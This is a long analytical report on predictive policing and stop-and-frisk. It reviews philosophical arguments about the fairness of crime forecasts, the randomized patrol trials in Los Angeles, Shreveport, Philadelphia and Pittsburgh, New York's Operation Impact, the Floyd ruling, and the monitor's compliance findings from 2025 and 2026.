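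Eidelson disagrees with Hellman about why the history matters. He argues that inequality is especially damaging when it follows race or another visible identity, because it feeds stereotypes and concentrates disadvantage within the same social networks. In his view, decisions that reproduce this pattern are harmful even if they rest on perfect knowledge. He writes mainly about opportunities such as jobs, but the reasoning extends to stops and arrests. If the forecasts and the cameras burden the same people equally, then on this view they are equally objectionable, and the intuition behind the counterfactual test is mistaken. A city following Eidelson would need to know only who is already disadvantaged and whether its policing adds to the disadvantage, not what caused a neighbourhood's crime.

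In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) hold that a model is unjust if its developers could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. They consider a gap in performance between groups worse if it has an unjust cause, as when exam-monitoring software works less well on darker skin partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. This standard could apply to policing. In the Bogotá simulation, forecasts missed much of the crime in districts where victims seldom reported it. A model would fail the standard if it gave a disadvantaged district worse forecasts and a survey could improve them without making forecasts disproportionately worse elsewhere.

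Loi and colleagues reply that this does not distinguish the forecasts from the cameras, since both operate in the same unjust society. That is true, but Lazar and Stone want to judge a prediction separately from what people do with it, partly because officials use predictions to justify decisions, and it would be circular to then judge the prediction by the decision. Their standard could help a city choose between two forecasting models, but not between a patrol and a street light.

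### Burdens, benefits and consent

Another objection to using forecasts to direct patrols applies regardless of why crime is concentrated in some areas. Even when a forecast is accurate and the patrols reduce crime, innocent people in flagged areas face more mistaken stops, searches and arrests than innocent people elsewhere. Critics of racial profiling similarly argue that, even if it works, it is unfair to burden innocent members of one group for everyone's safety.

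Risse and Zeckhauser, in *Racial Profiling* (2004), reply that an unequal burden can be fair if the group that bears it gains more than it loses. They defend only the use of race as information in investigations, not abusive policing or the use of race beyond what helps reduce crime. They also assume that profiling prevents more crime than equally costly and disruptive measures. Without that assumption, they say, profiling would have no moral justification.

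Risse and Zeckhauser's reasoning fits place-based forecasts better than racial profiling, because patrols mainly protect the places they visit. The people who face extra stops live among those who would otherwise be robbed, and are sometimes the same people. Risse and Zeckhauser also suggest compensating everyone police screen but do not arrest, so taxpayers share the burden, although they doubt money could make up for abuse.

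A measure that benefits a group can still leave some of its members worse off. If patrols mostly protect older shoppers and officers mostly stop young men, the neighbourhood may gain overall while the young men lose. The available alternatives also matter. In a footnote, Risse and Zeckhauser consider an equally effective measure that would burden the group less but cost more overall. They think, with some reservation, that the unequal burden would still be justified. A city might face this choice between patrols and a more expensive repair programme. Someone who thinks a city should use the least harmful measure that works would choose the repairs. This rule often leads to the same choice as the counterfactual test and requires no inquiry into history.

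Consent raises a further problem for the argument from benefit. The philosopher Jonathan Parry imagines an attacker sawing through the cable of a lift with a man inside. A bystander could save the man by shooting the attacker, but the man is a committed pacifist and refuses to be defended this way. Parry concludes that the bystander cannot justify the shooting by pointing to the man's safety. If the same holds for policing, a city cannot justify the burdens of extra patrols on innocent residents by pointing to the safety of neighbours who refuse those patrols.

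Residents can have serious reasons to refuse, though trivial or bigoted reasons would not count. They may distrust the police because of past abuse, or feel they owe less cooperation to institutions that have denied them a fair share of society's benefits. Parents may also refuse because they have a duty to protect their sons from violent encounters with officers.

The strength of this argument depends on how many people refuse. In a 2020 national Gallup poll, 19% of Black Americans wanted police to spend less time in their area and 81% wanted them to spend the same amount or more. If the 19% all refused extra patrols, and patrols protected everyone equally, the city could still count 81% of the benefit. The refusals would change the result only if the benefits barely exceeded the burdens. However, Gallup did not ask about forecasts, and a national average is weak evidence about one neighbourhood.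 A city should therefore ask residents before it adds patrols, floodlights or cameras, although the counterfactual test does not require it to.

### Mixed causes of crime

Real hot spots often have several causes, some unjust and some not. For example, a block in a segregated neighbourhood with several late-night bars might have eight times the city's average robbery rate, but would have three times the average in a just society. Past robberies on the block would still predict future ones in that society, so the data seem to pass the test. But Loi and colleagues say that neighbourhood crime data fail because their predictive value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and by that standard the data for this block fail.

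The obvious fix is to treat passing the test as a matter of degree, although this is difficult because nobody can observe the robbery rate in a just society. The block's robbery rate is now eight times the average, an excess of seven times the average. In a just society it would be three times the average, an excess of twice the average, so five sevenths of the current excess depends on injustice. The larger that fraction is, the more cautious the city could be about punitive measures.

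Loi and colleagues respond to this kind of doubt by asking only for reasonable confidence. People can be fairly sure that in a just society eyewitnesses would still be useful, and that a postcode would predict loan repayment much less well than it does now. This is convincing for clear cases, but it helps less with a block whose robberies have three or four causes, because two well-informed people could imagine different just societies and reach different conclusions.

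Segregation may explain why one neighbourhood has more crime than another, but it does not explain why one block has many robberies and the next has none. Weisburd and Zastrow found that most streets were fairly quiet even in the hardest-hit parts of the Bronx. Some of the difference between blocks may come from abandoned buildings, which can result from disinvestment, but some probably comes from bars, shops and bus stops, which would attract crime in a just society too. This weakens the claim that past crime would predict future crime poorly without injustice, at least for individual blocks. Neighbourhood-wide causes may matter more in the districts with the most crime, where Chalfin and colleagues found that crime was least clustered.

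Officials cannot tell from a crime count alone which of these causes are at work. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue more broadly that under structural injustice, algorithms left to themselves cannot model well enough which cases are relevantly similar. Two blocks with 20 robberies each get the same forecast, whatever caused the robberies. To apply the test, a city would have to investigate each block, and it might also learn what to repair.

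### Protection now and the cost of caution

Victims of crime cannot wait for a city to undo segregation. Jerry Ratcliffe pointed out that most people shot in Philadelphia are not white and are shot close to home. Many of the people who would face fewer unnecessary searches under more cautious policing are therefore also among those who most need protection. If a city withholds patrols because injustice caused the violence, and provides nothing else that works, it leaves the victims of that injustice exposed to more violence.

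The principle allows patrols but calls for greater caution, which a city could show by sending officers without a mandate to search people, limiting patrols to serious violence, or ending them once other measures take effect. Loi and colleagues also accept that supportive measures alone seem inadequate when a camera detects a crime in progress. A forecast that another shooting is likely within two weeks falls between that case and chronic violence. The city may have time to send a mediator, but not to rebuild a street. The principle offers little guidance on how much risk residents should bear while slower measures take effect.

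In a footnote, Loi and colleagues concede that supportive measures may prevent less crime than extra police. Suppose patrols would prevent ten robberies but lead officers to stop 200 innocent people, while street lights would prevent seven robberies without any stops. The principle favours the lights, but it does not settle whether avoiding the 200 stops is worth three more robberies. If the lights prevented no robberies, hardly anyone would accept them as a substitute for patrols. The choice therefore depends on evidence about what each measure achieves, which philosophical argument cannot supply.

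They reply that police presence can itself be supportive. Using crime data to send officers who act as neighbours and help residents would be less objectionable than using it to send an outside force that watches and controls them. This answers much of the worry about leaving victims unprotected. It also makes the principle easier to evade, since a department could call any patrol supportive and carry on as before. To guard against that, a city could count how many people the officers stop and search, and ask residents whether they want the officers there.

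## Patrols sent by forecast: trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh

Police departments in Los Angeles, Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh have each taken part in a controlled trial in which officers patrolled places that a statistical model had chosen. The trials bear on whether extra patrols in high-crime places prevent crime, and on whether a model chooses better places than a simple map of past crime. These questions are separate because patrols might prevent crime even if the model chooses no better than the map.

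### Los Angeles

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the self-exciting model behind PredPol with three crime analysts from the Los Angeles police. Between November 2011 and January 2013, the model and an analyst each produced daily maps for three police divisions. Each map marked 20 squares, 150 metres wide, where burglaries, car thefts or thefts from vehicles were predicted during the next patrol period. A computer chose at random which map officers received that day. The two kinds of map looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew about the difference. Officers visited the squares when they had spare time, for about 20 minutes on average, and did whatever they thought best there.

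On days when the marked squares came from the model, 4.2% of the target crimes happened inside them, compared with 2.2% on days when analysts chose the squares. The squares covered between 0.4% and 1.3% of each division.

The best-known result is a 7.4% reduction in crime from patrols based on the model, compared with having no such patrols. Mohler and colleagues measured how daily crime in a division varied with the number of minutes officers spent in the squares. On days when patrols followed the model, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week than the 58 expected in a division without these patrols. On days when patrols followed the analysts' maps, the estimated effect was about half as large and could easily be due to chance. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations,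 wrongly describes the 7.4% as a reduction compared with patrols based on the analysts' maps.

They did not report a test of the difference between the two effects. In a rough test based on their standard errors, the difference is only about three quarters of its own standard error. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before calling it statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

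Another weakness of the 7.4% figure is that the trial randomized the maps but not how long officers patrolled. Officers have less spare time on days with many emergency calls, and those days often have more crime. Longer patrols would therefore coincide with less crime even if they prevented none. Comparing crime on days with the model's map and days with the analyst's map avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on 62 days with the model's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. The third division can't be compared in the same way because its published counts leave out some of the analyst's shifts. These figures show no clear benefit from the model, although the trial was too small to rule out a benefit of a few percent.

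Several of the researchers also had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used arrest data from the same trial to look for racial bias. They found no significant difference in the share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group between days when the model directed patrols and days when analysts did.

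The comparison could not detect a bias present on both kinds of day, and both the model and the analysts relied on police crime records. If 40% of the people arrested under either map had been Black, when unbiased policing would have led to 25%, the study would still have found no difference. Finding such a bias would require an outside benchmark, like the drug-use survey in the Oakland simulation. Arrest data also leave out everyone officers stopped, questioned and let go.

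### Shreveport

In Shreveport, Louisiana, the police department built its own model to forecast property crime from crime records, calls about disorder, seasonal patterns and juvenile arrests. RAND, a research organization, evaluated the model in a randomized trial in which officers used the forecasts to direct patrols in three areas but not in three others. Over the whole trial, the forecasts had no significant effect on property crime.

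*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), the review that Youngsub Lee presented to the National Academies workshop, reports that property crime fell by 35% in the first four months where the department dedicated staff to the project, but the fall did not last. Elsewhere, the officers on the project also had to answer ordinary calls. RAND's researchers thought the programme might have failed because police did not keep up the planned patrols. If so, we can learn little from the trial about whether the forecasts were any good, but it shows that a department can find it hard to keep acting on them for months. The trial also had only six areas, so local events in one or two of them could hide a real effect or create a false one.

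### Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, were more interested in what officers should do with a forecast than in how accurate it was. They randomly assigned 20 of the city's 22 police districts to four groups of five:

- In the awareness group, officers heard at roll call which places the software had flagged, and supervisors asked them to pay attention to those places when they could.
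- In the marked car group, a police car with uniformed officers spent the shift patrolling the flagged places.
- In the unmarked car group, officers did the same in an ordinary-looking car, often in plain clothes.
- In the control group, officers worked as usual and did not see the forecasts.

The forecasts came from HunchLab, a commercial program that combined past crimes with information such as household incomes and the locations of schools and bus stops. Each day it flagged three 500-foot-wide squares in every district for one eight-hour shift. The trial covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015. The researchers then reassigned the districts and studied violent crime for three months the following winter.

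The districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the flagged squares than the control districts, which by Ratcliffe's account amounted to three fewer crimes. The plausible effects range from a 73% decrease to a 78% increase, so chance could explain the difference. Property crime was also lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, so there was no sign that offenders had waited for them to go, but chance could explain that result too. Neither the roll-call announcements nor the unmarked cars reduced property crime.

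Violent crime was 56% higher in the awareness districts and 24% higher in the marked-car districts than in the control districts. CrimeSolutions, which rates the programme as ineffective, calls both differences statistically significant, but Ratcliffe and colleagues report that neither was. The five control districts together had only 24 violent crimes in their target areas in three months, so a few more or fewer could change the percentages a great deal.

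Because the squares were small and the shifts short, the software had few crimes to predict. On about 40% of the property crime shifts, a control district had no property crime at all. Officers also spent much of their time outside their target areas. Researchers who rode along on 101 shifts found that at least half of the cars were in those areas for only about three and a half hours out of eight. HunchLab's makers had heard from another city that officers got bored when the software kept sending them to the same place, so in Philadelphia they had it vary its top choices slightly at random. This made the forecasts less accurate.

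The control districts had neither the forecasts nor a dedicated car, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the car. The awareness group came closest to testing the information alone, and it showed no benefit.

### Pittsburgh

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from Pittsburgh. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a year-long trial there that began in November 2017. The researchers forecast homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults, excluding domestic incidents. Each week they gave the police 36 hot spots to patrol, each 500 feet wide, which together covered 0.5% of the city.

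The researchers split each of the city's six police zones in half. Officers received the hot spots in one half one week and those in the other half the next. The researchers withheld the remaining hot spots for comparison. Officers visited their assigned hot spots between emergency calls, by car or on foot, and each hot spot received an average of 35.5 minutes of patrol a day.

Over the year, the patrolled hot spots had 71 serious violent crimes, 25.3% fewer than the 95 in the comparison hot spots. They also had 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims, a difference of 39.7%. Crime was slightly lower in the squares next to the patrolled hot spots too, so the researchers found no evidence of displacement.

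A difference of 24 between counts of this size is slightly less than two standard errors, so it is borderline evidence on its own. The stronger statistical evidence comes from a regression of crime on the number of patrols, in which foot patrols were associated with significantly less violence and car patrols had no detectable benefit. These comparisons were not randomized, because officers chose whether to walk or drive and how often to visit. They might, for example, have walked more in places that were already becoming safer. Fitzpatrick and colleagues checked whether officers favoured places with more or less crime and found no correlation between the number of patrols a hot spot received and its crime in comparison weeks.

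The patrols were cheap because they used officers' spare time. The researchers estimated that the patrols cost less than $300,000 and saved $3.4 million by preventing crime. Although the reduction was large on a few blocks, the 24 crimes were only 1.6% of the city's serious violent crime that year.

### Do extra patrols reduce crime?

Researchers have studied patrols much more than forecasting software. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder were reported for 80% of police interventions in hot spots. CrimeSolutions rates hot spots policing as effective against crime overall, and as promising against violent crime and against property crime.

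*Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies of extra patrols across whole beats, precincts or cities. Crime fell by an average of 9% or 6%, depending on the statistical method, and only the 9% estimate was statistically significant. Areas with bigger increases in patrol tended to have bigger reductions in crime, and there was no significant displacement. These averages cover large areas, so they do not measure the effect of patrols on the blocks with the most crime. Weisburd and colleagues expect departments to prevent more crime if they concentrate patrols at particular places and times.

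A large experiment in Bogotá is a reason for caution, because it suggests that some crime moved to other streets. In *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled policing, more municipal services, both or neither. They concluded that the effects on other streets outweighed the direct effects. Interviews with more than 130 offenders, cited by Ratcliffe and colleagues, also suggest that patrols can displace crime. If two police cars drove past within a short time, 63% said they would offend at another time or place, and 23% said they would give up for the day.

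Extra patrols therefore probably prevent some crime, and the American studies mostly find that they do not just push it into nearby areas. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and it may shrink when a city adds patrols to hundreds of streets at once, as Bogotá did.

### Does a model beat a simple map?

The Los Angeles analysts were a weak benchmark for the model. They mostly placed their squares where crimes had just happened, and their choices were no more accurate than ranking squares by the number of crimes in the past seven days. In the Southwest division, only 27% of an analyst's squares appeared again the next day, compared with 97% of the model's. Even after 30 days, 62% of the model's squares were unchanged. Much of the model's advantage may have come from staying with long-running hot spots, which a map of the past year's crimes would also show, but the field trial did not include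 such a map.

Before their trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested ten forecasting methods on three years of Pittsburgh records. For the highest-ranked 3% of the city, about the most that police can usually patrol, the most accurate method was an average of each square's crimes over the previous 12 months. A self-exciting model of the kind PredPol used was one of the two least accurate. At the National Academies workshop, Ratcliffe described a Swedish study in which adding other data made forecasts more accurate, but past crimes alone still predicted well.

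In Pittsburgh, a more complex model was useful for finding temporary hot spots. Half of the hot spots in the trial were chronic ones, which the researchers identified from the 12-month average. The other half were temporary, and the researchers found them with a neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples. They used it to predict which squares were likely to see violence rise above its usual level. Over the year, the temporary hot spots covered 9% of the city and the chronic ones 1.8%. Fitzpatrick and colleagues consider patrolling temporary hot spots fairer, because residents of more areas receive some protection and police do not concentrate on the same few places.

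Spreading patrols out in this way prevented fewer crimes. Patrolled temporary hot spots had five fewer serious violent crimes than the comparison ones, while chronic hot spots given about the same patrol time had 19 fewer. The counterfactual test that Loi and colleagues propose might still favour patrolling some temporary hot spots, such as those caused by one person's brief run of robberies.

Of the 161 studies in the 2024 review, only six tested a forecast in the field, and only three of those checked for displacement. The other 155 used past data. Of these, 134 tested a specific prediction model, and 130 of those reported favourable results, partly because, according to the review, researchers and journals are less likely to publish failures. The review excluded models that use only police crime data, so it does not cover the Los Angeles trial.

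One of the three stronger studies took place in Lowell, Massachusetts, where researchers found hot spots by ranking emergency calls and asking officers about local conditions. Police analysed the problems at half of the 34 hot spots and chose measures to suit them. Emergency calls about crime and disorder fell by 19.8% there compared with the other half. This is one of the best results in the review, and it did not depend on a sophisticated forecast.

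In a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions that PredPol's successor, Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost none matched a reported crime, according to R Street. This is weaker evidence against the software than it seems, because a low match rate is normal for small squares and short periods. In the Los Angeles trial, officers received about 8,700 of the model's squares, and only 81 target crimes happened inside them, or fewer than one per hundred squares. The analysts' squares did about half as well. Patrols also lower the match rate if they deter crime. Showing that the software was worse than a simple map would require scoring both on the same days.

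### What became of the software

Early users often judged PredPol by comparing crime before and after they adopted it. In 2013, Atlanta's police tried it in two zones, which were not chosen at random. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones while rising in the zones without it, and the police then extended it to the whole city. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, however, concluded that they learned little from the software that they did not already know.

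The inspector general of the Los Angeles police found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime, and the department stopped using it in 2020. That year Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, became the first American city to ban predictive policing.

Forecasting has outlasted its best-known products. ShotSpotter, a company that sells gunshot sensors, bought HunchLab in 2018 and renamed it ShotSpotter Missions. The company, now called SoundThinking, later took over Geolitica's customers and sells forecasting as part of a larger set of products. Speakers at the National Academies workshop said the term "predictive policing" is going out of use, while the everyday software of police departments commonly includes forecasts. This could make forecasts harder for residents to scrutinize, because a city council may approve a general software contract without ever voting separately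 on forecasting.

### What officers do when they arrive

A forecast does not determine how much a patrol burdens residents. Under Pittsburgh police policy, officers on these patrols were to talk with residents, warn them about possible violence, ask about dangerous places, and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, in which officers punish even minor offences. Officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols or in the half hour after them. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances.

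This is good evidence that a department can patrol hot spots and reduce violence without making many arrests. It is weaker evidence that residents found the patrols supportive, because the published results do not include how many people officers stopped or searched, or what residents thought of the patrols. Fitzpatrick and colleagues call for more research on relations between police and residents.

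The Los Angeles trial left tactics to the officers. Some may have looked for minor offences while others chatted with shopkeepers, but the researchers recorded only how long officers stayed. In Philadelphia, marked cars were meant to deter people who saw them, without officers having to stop anyone. Officers in unmarked cars were meant to watch people unnoticed and catch them committing crimes, so their method relied on surveillance and arrests. The unmarked cars showed no benefit for property crime, though some officers suspected that residents had learned to recognize them.

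Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite a review that found larger reductions in crime when police in hot spots worked with residents or addressed local problems than when they relied on enforcement. The less punitive approach may therefore also be more effective. But the approach officers take depends on what commanders ask for. If Pittsburgh had judged its officers by the number of people they stopped, the same short visits to the same 36 hot spots could have led to thousands of searches.

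## Stop-and-frisk in New York's high-crime zones

In January 2003 the New York Police Department sent about 1,500 new officers, roughly two thirds of its academy graduates, to 24 high-crime areas it called impact zones. Under this programme, Operation Impact, the department added patrols, as in the trials above, and also encouraged the officers to use stop-and-frisk, in which police stop, question and sometimes search pedestrians on suspicion.

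The police used crime records to help choose the zones, as MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016) describe in *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests*. Precinct commanders nominated hot spots, analysts mapped the crimes there and suggested better boundaries, and the police commissioner made the final choice. All but one of the city's 76 precincts had a zone at some point between 2004 and 2012. Most zones were in high-crime precincts with a Black and Latino majority, including parts of Harlem, the Bronx and Brooklyn.

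Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer may stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime and pat them down on reasonable suspicion that they are armed. This is a lower standard than probable cause, which officers need for an arrest. The court has also let officers count an area's crime level as one reason for suspicion, according to *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023). A crime map can therefore influence where officers patrol and also help them justify stopping someone there. The small areas inside impact zones averaged about five recorded crimes a month, and an officer can infer very little about any one passer-by from that figure.

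### Who was stopped and what officers found

Recorded stops across the city rose from 160,851 in 2003 to about 685,000 in 2011. They grew by 14.2% a year in the impact zones and 4.2% a year elsewhere.

The fullest account of these stops is federal judge Shira Scheindlin's 2013 ruling in *Floyd v. City of New York*, which covers 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Officers frisked people in 52% of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5% of the frisks. They made an arrest in 6% of stops, issued a summons in another 6%, and did neither in the remaining 88%. MacDonald and colleagues report that officers seized guns in less than 1% of stops.

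Of the people stopped, 52% were Black, 31% Hispanic and 10% white, in a city whose population was about 23% Black, 29% Hispanic and 33% white. Relative to population, officers stopped Black New Yorkers about seven times as often as white New Yorkers.

### Crime in the impact zones

MacDonald and colleagues counted recorded crimes each month in 8,091 census block groups, small statistical areas that usually cover a few city blocks. They used difference-in-differences to compare areas that became impact zones with other areas in the same precinct in the same month. They estimated that becoming an impact zone reduced total recorded crime by about 12% (a coefficient of −0.124 on the logarithm of the crime count), burglary by 46% and robbery by about 15%.

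Areas next to the zones had 7% less crime overall but about 5% more robberies, so some robbers may have moved a few blocks. Recorded weapons offences in the zones rose by 37%, mainly because officers were finding knives on the people they searched. This is the first half of a feedback loop, in which searches add to recorded crime and recorded crime leads to more searches. Total arrests rose by 53%.

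Commanders may have chosen areas where crime had just risen and would have fallen anyway. When the researchers allowed for crime in the two months before an area became a zone, the estimated reduction was 10%.

A more serious concern is that the main equation adjusts for conditions in each precinct each month but not for each small area's usual level of crime, which a standard difference-in-differences comparison would remove. When MacDonald and colleagues added that adjustment, the effects became much smaller and the reduction in total crime was no longer statistically significant, though the reductions in robbery, assault and burglary remained significant. They prefer their original version because the adjusted one treats neighbouring areas as independent, although those areas became zones together. But ignoring such links usually makes results look too certain, so it does not explain why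 the effects shrank. The zones probably reduced robbery and burglary, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

### Vague suspicion and observed behaviour

Officers recorded the reasons for each stop by ticking boxes on a form. MacDonald and colleagues used these boxes to separate two kinds of stop. They labelled a stop "probable cause" if the officer reported behaviour that suggested a drug deal, a violent crime or someone "casing" a victim or a building, and "general suspicion" if the officer ticked only reasons such as furtive movements, a suspicious bulge, evasive behaviour or matching a description.

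In the impact zones, each additional probable-cause stop in a month was associated with about 1% less crime. Additional general-suspicion stops had no consistent association with crime. They were associated with slightly fewer assaults but slightly more burglaries and minor offences, and the estimate for total crime was close to zero. General-suspicion stops were about 50% more common than probable-cause stops and made up most of the stops that the programme added.

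Even stops based on probable cause had a tiny effect. An average area in a zone had about five crimes and 4.15 such stops a month. According to the researchers' formula, 100 of these stops in a month would prevent about three crimes, while the actual 4.15 would prevent about one crime every five months. The stops can therefore explain only part of a 12% reduction in crime, and much of the rest may have come from the visible presence of so many officers.

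Officers decided whom to stop, so this was not an experiment. They may have made more probable-cause stops in places where they were also more alert in other ways. Jeffrey Fagan, one of the three researchers, was also an expert witness for the people suing the city in *Floyd*. But the researchers concluded that the impact zones reduced crime, so their results do not simply favour that side.

*Do Stop, Question, and Frisk Practices Deter Crime?*, by David Weisburd, Alese Wooditch and colleagues (2015), was more favourable to stops in general. They examined how stops and crime varied from week to week on New York street segments and found a statistically significant but modest deterrent effect, which MacDonald and colleagues report as a 2% reduction in crime.

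The two studies measured different things. The street-level study pooled all stops, so a small benefit from well-founded stops could produce a modest average effect even if the other stops achieved nothing. It also could not separate the effect of a stop from the effect of the officer's presence. If two officers spend an evening on a block and question four people, the block may be quieter because people saw the officers.

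The results also depend on the size of the areas studied. Data for a single street segment can show a brief, local effect that disappears in monthly figures for several blocks. But police often record every stop and crime in a large housing project at a single address, which may be well back from the street. Drug markets can also extend over several segments. MacDonald and colleagues chose larger areas partly for these reasons. Neither study suggests that hundreds of thousands of stops produced a large fall in crime.

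### Schooling and health

The policing also harmed some children. Legewie and Fagan (2019), in *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, used school records for more than 250,000 New Yorkers aged 9 to 15. Because the police created impact zones at different times, the researchers could compare changes in test scores between neighbourhoods that already had a zone and those that did not. Scores fell among Black boys in the neighbourhoods with more police, with a larger effect on older boys. The study found no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic students.

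The pattern in test scores fits policing better than other effects of neighbourhood decline, such as the rise in crime that attracted the police. Officers mostly stopped young men, while rising crime would probably have affected Black girls on the same streets as well. But the study measured exposure to the whole programme, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from stops a boy experienced himself and how much from seeing or fearing them.

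Petersen and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. They found 40 studies of pedestrian stops, 33 from the United States and seven from Europe. Crime was 13% lower in areas with stop programmes than in comparison areas, with a plausible range of 9% to 16%. It was also 7% lower in nearby areas, so crime did not seem to have moved there.

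People whom police had stopped fared worse than those whom they had not:

| Outcome | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a mental health problem | 46% higher | 24% to 72% |
| Odds of a physical health problem | 36% higher | 14% to 62% |
| Attitudes to police | 0.38 standard deviations worse | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Self-reported offending | 0.30 standard deviations higher | 0.12 to 0.48 |

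When the odds of a problem rise by 46%, the share of people affected rises by less. If 20% of people whom police have not stopped have a mental health problem, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Raising these odds by 46% gives 0.365, or about 27% of people. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Petersen and colleagues translate the last two rows into changes of 18.6% and 15%.

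The evidence that stops caused these problems is weak. In many studies, it was unclear whether the stop or the problem came first. Someone who is already anxious may seem nervous to an officer, and a teenager who breaks the law more often gives police more reasons to stop him. Both could produce the differences in the table even if stops did no harm. The harm to mental health appeared larger for young people, but there were too few studies to compare racial groups. Surveys of whole neighbourhoods found no effect on attitudes to police, so any damage to trust may be mainly among the people stopped.

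The evidence on crime is also limited, because only one of the crime studies was a randomized trial and many programmes combined stops with extra patrols. Petersen and colleagues found it difficult to recommend stops over other police measures, because reviews of hot spots policing and of problem-oriented policing, which tackles the causes of a local problem, generally show larger reductions in crime, based on better studies and often without the same harms.

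### The Floyd ruling

David Floyd and other Black and Hispanic New Yorkers sued the city on behalf of everyone the police had stopped unlawfully. In August 2013 Judge Scheindlin ruled that the city had violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, because officers had made at least 200,000 stops without reasonable suspicion. She also ruled that it had violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because the police had targeted Black and Hispanic people for stops on the basis that these groups appeared often in police records of crime suspects.

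The city argued that the racial makeup of the people stopped matched that of the suspects whom victims and witnesses described. Scheindlin rejected this comparison because nearly nine in ten stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons. If most of the people stopped had done nothing wrong, she saw no reason to expect their racial makeup to match that of criminal suspects. She relied partly on Fagan's analysis, which found more stops in areas with more Black and Hispanic residents even after he accounted for crime.

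Judge Shira Scheindlin ordered the New York Police Department to change its stop-and-frisk practices and appointed a monitor to check its progress, but she did not ban stop-and-frisk. She said the case was about whether the stops were constitutional, not whether they worked.

### Crime as stops fell

Stops had begun to fall before the ruling. Police recorded about 533,000 in 2012, 192,000 in 2013 and fewer than 12,000 in 2017, a drop of 98% from the 2011 peak. Murders fell from 515 in 2011 to 292 in 2017.

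These figures contradict the prediction that crime would surge without mass stops. In a 2013 *Wall Street Journal* article titled *How to Increase the Crime Rate Nationwide*, the commentator Heather Mac Donald had warned against abandoning the tactic. Many other things changed in those years, so the figures don't rule out that stops had some effect. A 2% reduction would be impossible to see in citywide totals.

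Crime in New York has fallen both when stops were becoming rarer and when they were becoming more common. Murders rose to 488 in 2021, when officers reported fewer than 9,000 stops, but murder had also risen sharply across the country from 2020. Stops then increased again while murders and shootings fell. Murders and shootings were at historic lows in September 2026, according to ABC7 New York's *NYC Council to question NYPD on how crime data is collected* (2026). Major crime in August was 6.6% lower than a year earlier, although felony assaults were up by 3.1%.

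### Stops and compliance in 2025 and 2026

Police reported fewer than 30,000 stops in 2025, compared with more than 680,000 in 2011, according to Chaffers (2026) in *NYPD specialized units keep making unconstitutional stops*. The NYPD Independent Monitor compared body camera videos with stop reports and estimated that officers failed to report more than 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18%. Including these brings the total to about 31,000, still less than a twentieth of the recorded peak.

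The department has yet to comply fully with the 2013 order. The current monitor is the lawyer Mylan Denerstein, whose team watches videos of a random sample of stops and judges whether each was lawful. According to her *Thirty-Second Report* (2026), 91% of stops, 76% of frisks and 75% of searches were lawful in the last quarter of 2025. When officers acted on their own observations rather than on an emergency call or a witness's account, the figures were 83%, 63% and 57%. Supervisors judged only 2% of the stops in the sample to be unlawful, while the monitor's team judged 9% to be.

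Officers who break the rules seldom face consequences. Police auditors identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches over four quarters, and according to Denerstein's *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (2026), only eight led to formal discipline.

The nearest successors to the impact zone patrols are the Neighborhood Safety Teams, which Mayor Eric Adams announced in 2022 for 34 high-crime police commands. They drive unmarked cars, look for illegal guns and seldom answer emergency calls. The *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026) examined 603 stops that these teams and two similar kinds of unit made in 2025. Of the people stopped, 67% were Black and 25% Hispanic.

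| | Special units | Other officers |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful stops | 83% | 94% |
| Lawful frisks | 69% | 83% |
| Lawful searches | 62% | 79% |
| Stops that led to an arrest | 21% | 44% |

The gap in arrests arises partly because other officers more often respond to a call about a particular crime. But even among stops that officers initiated themselves, the special units made arrests in 14% of stops, compared with 24% for other officers.

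Some of the written reasons for the stops look copied. One evening in January 2025, two officers from the same team filed reports on stops 18 minutes apart. Both described a "straight edge object" at least three inches long that weighed down the person's clothing and resembled part of a gun. One person had no weapon and the other had a toy pistol. Both officers also wrote that the stop was in a high-crime area.

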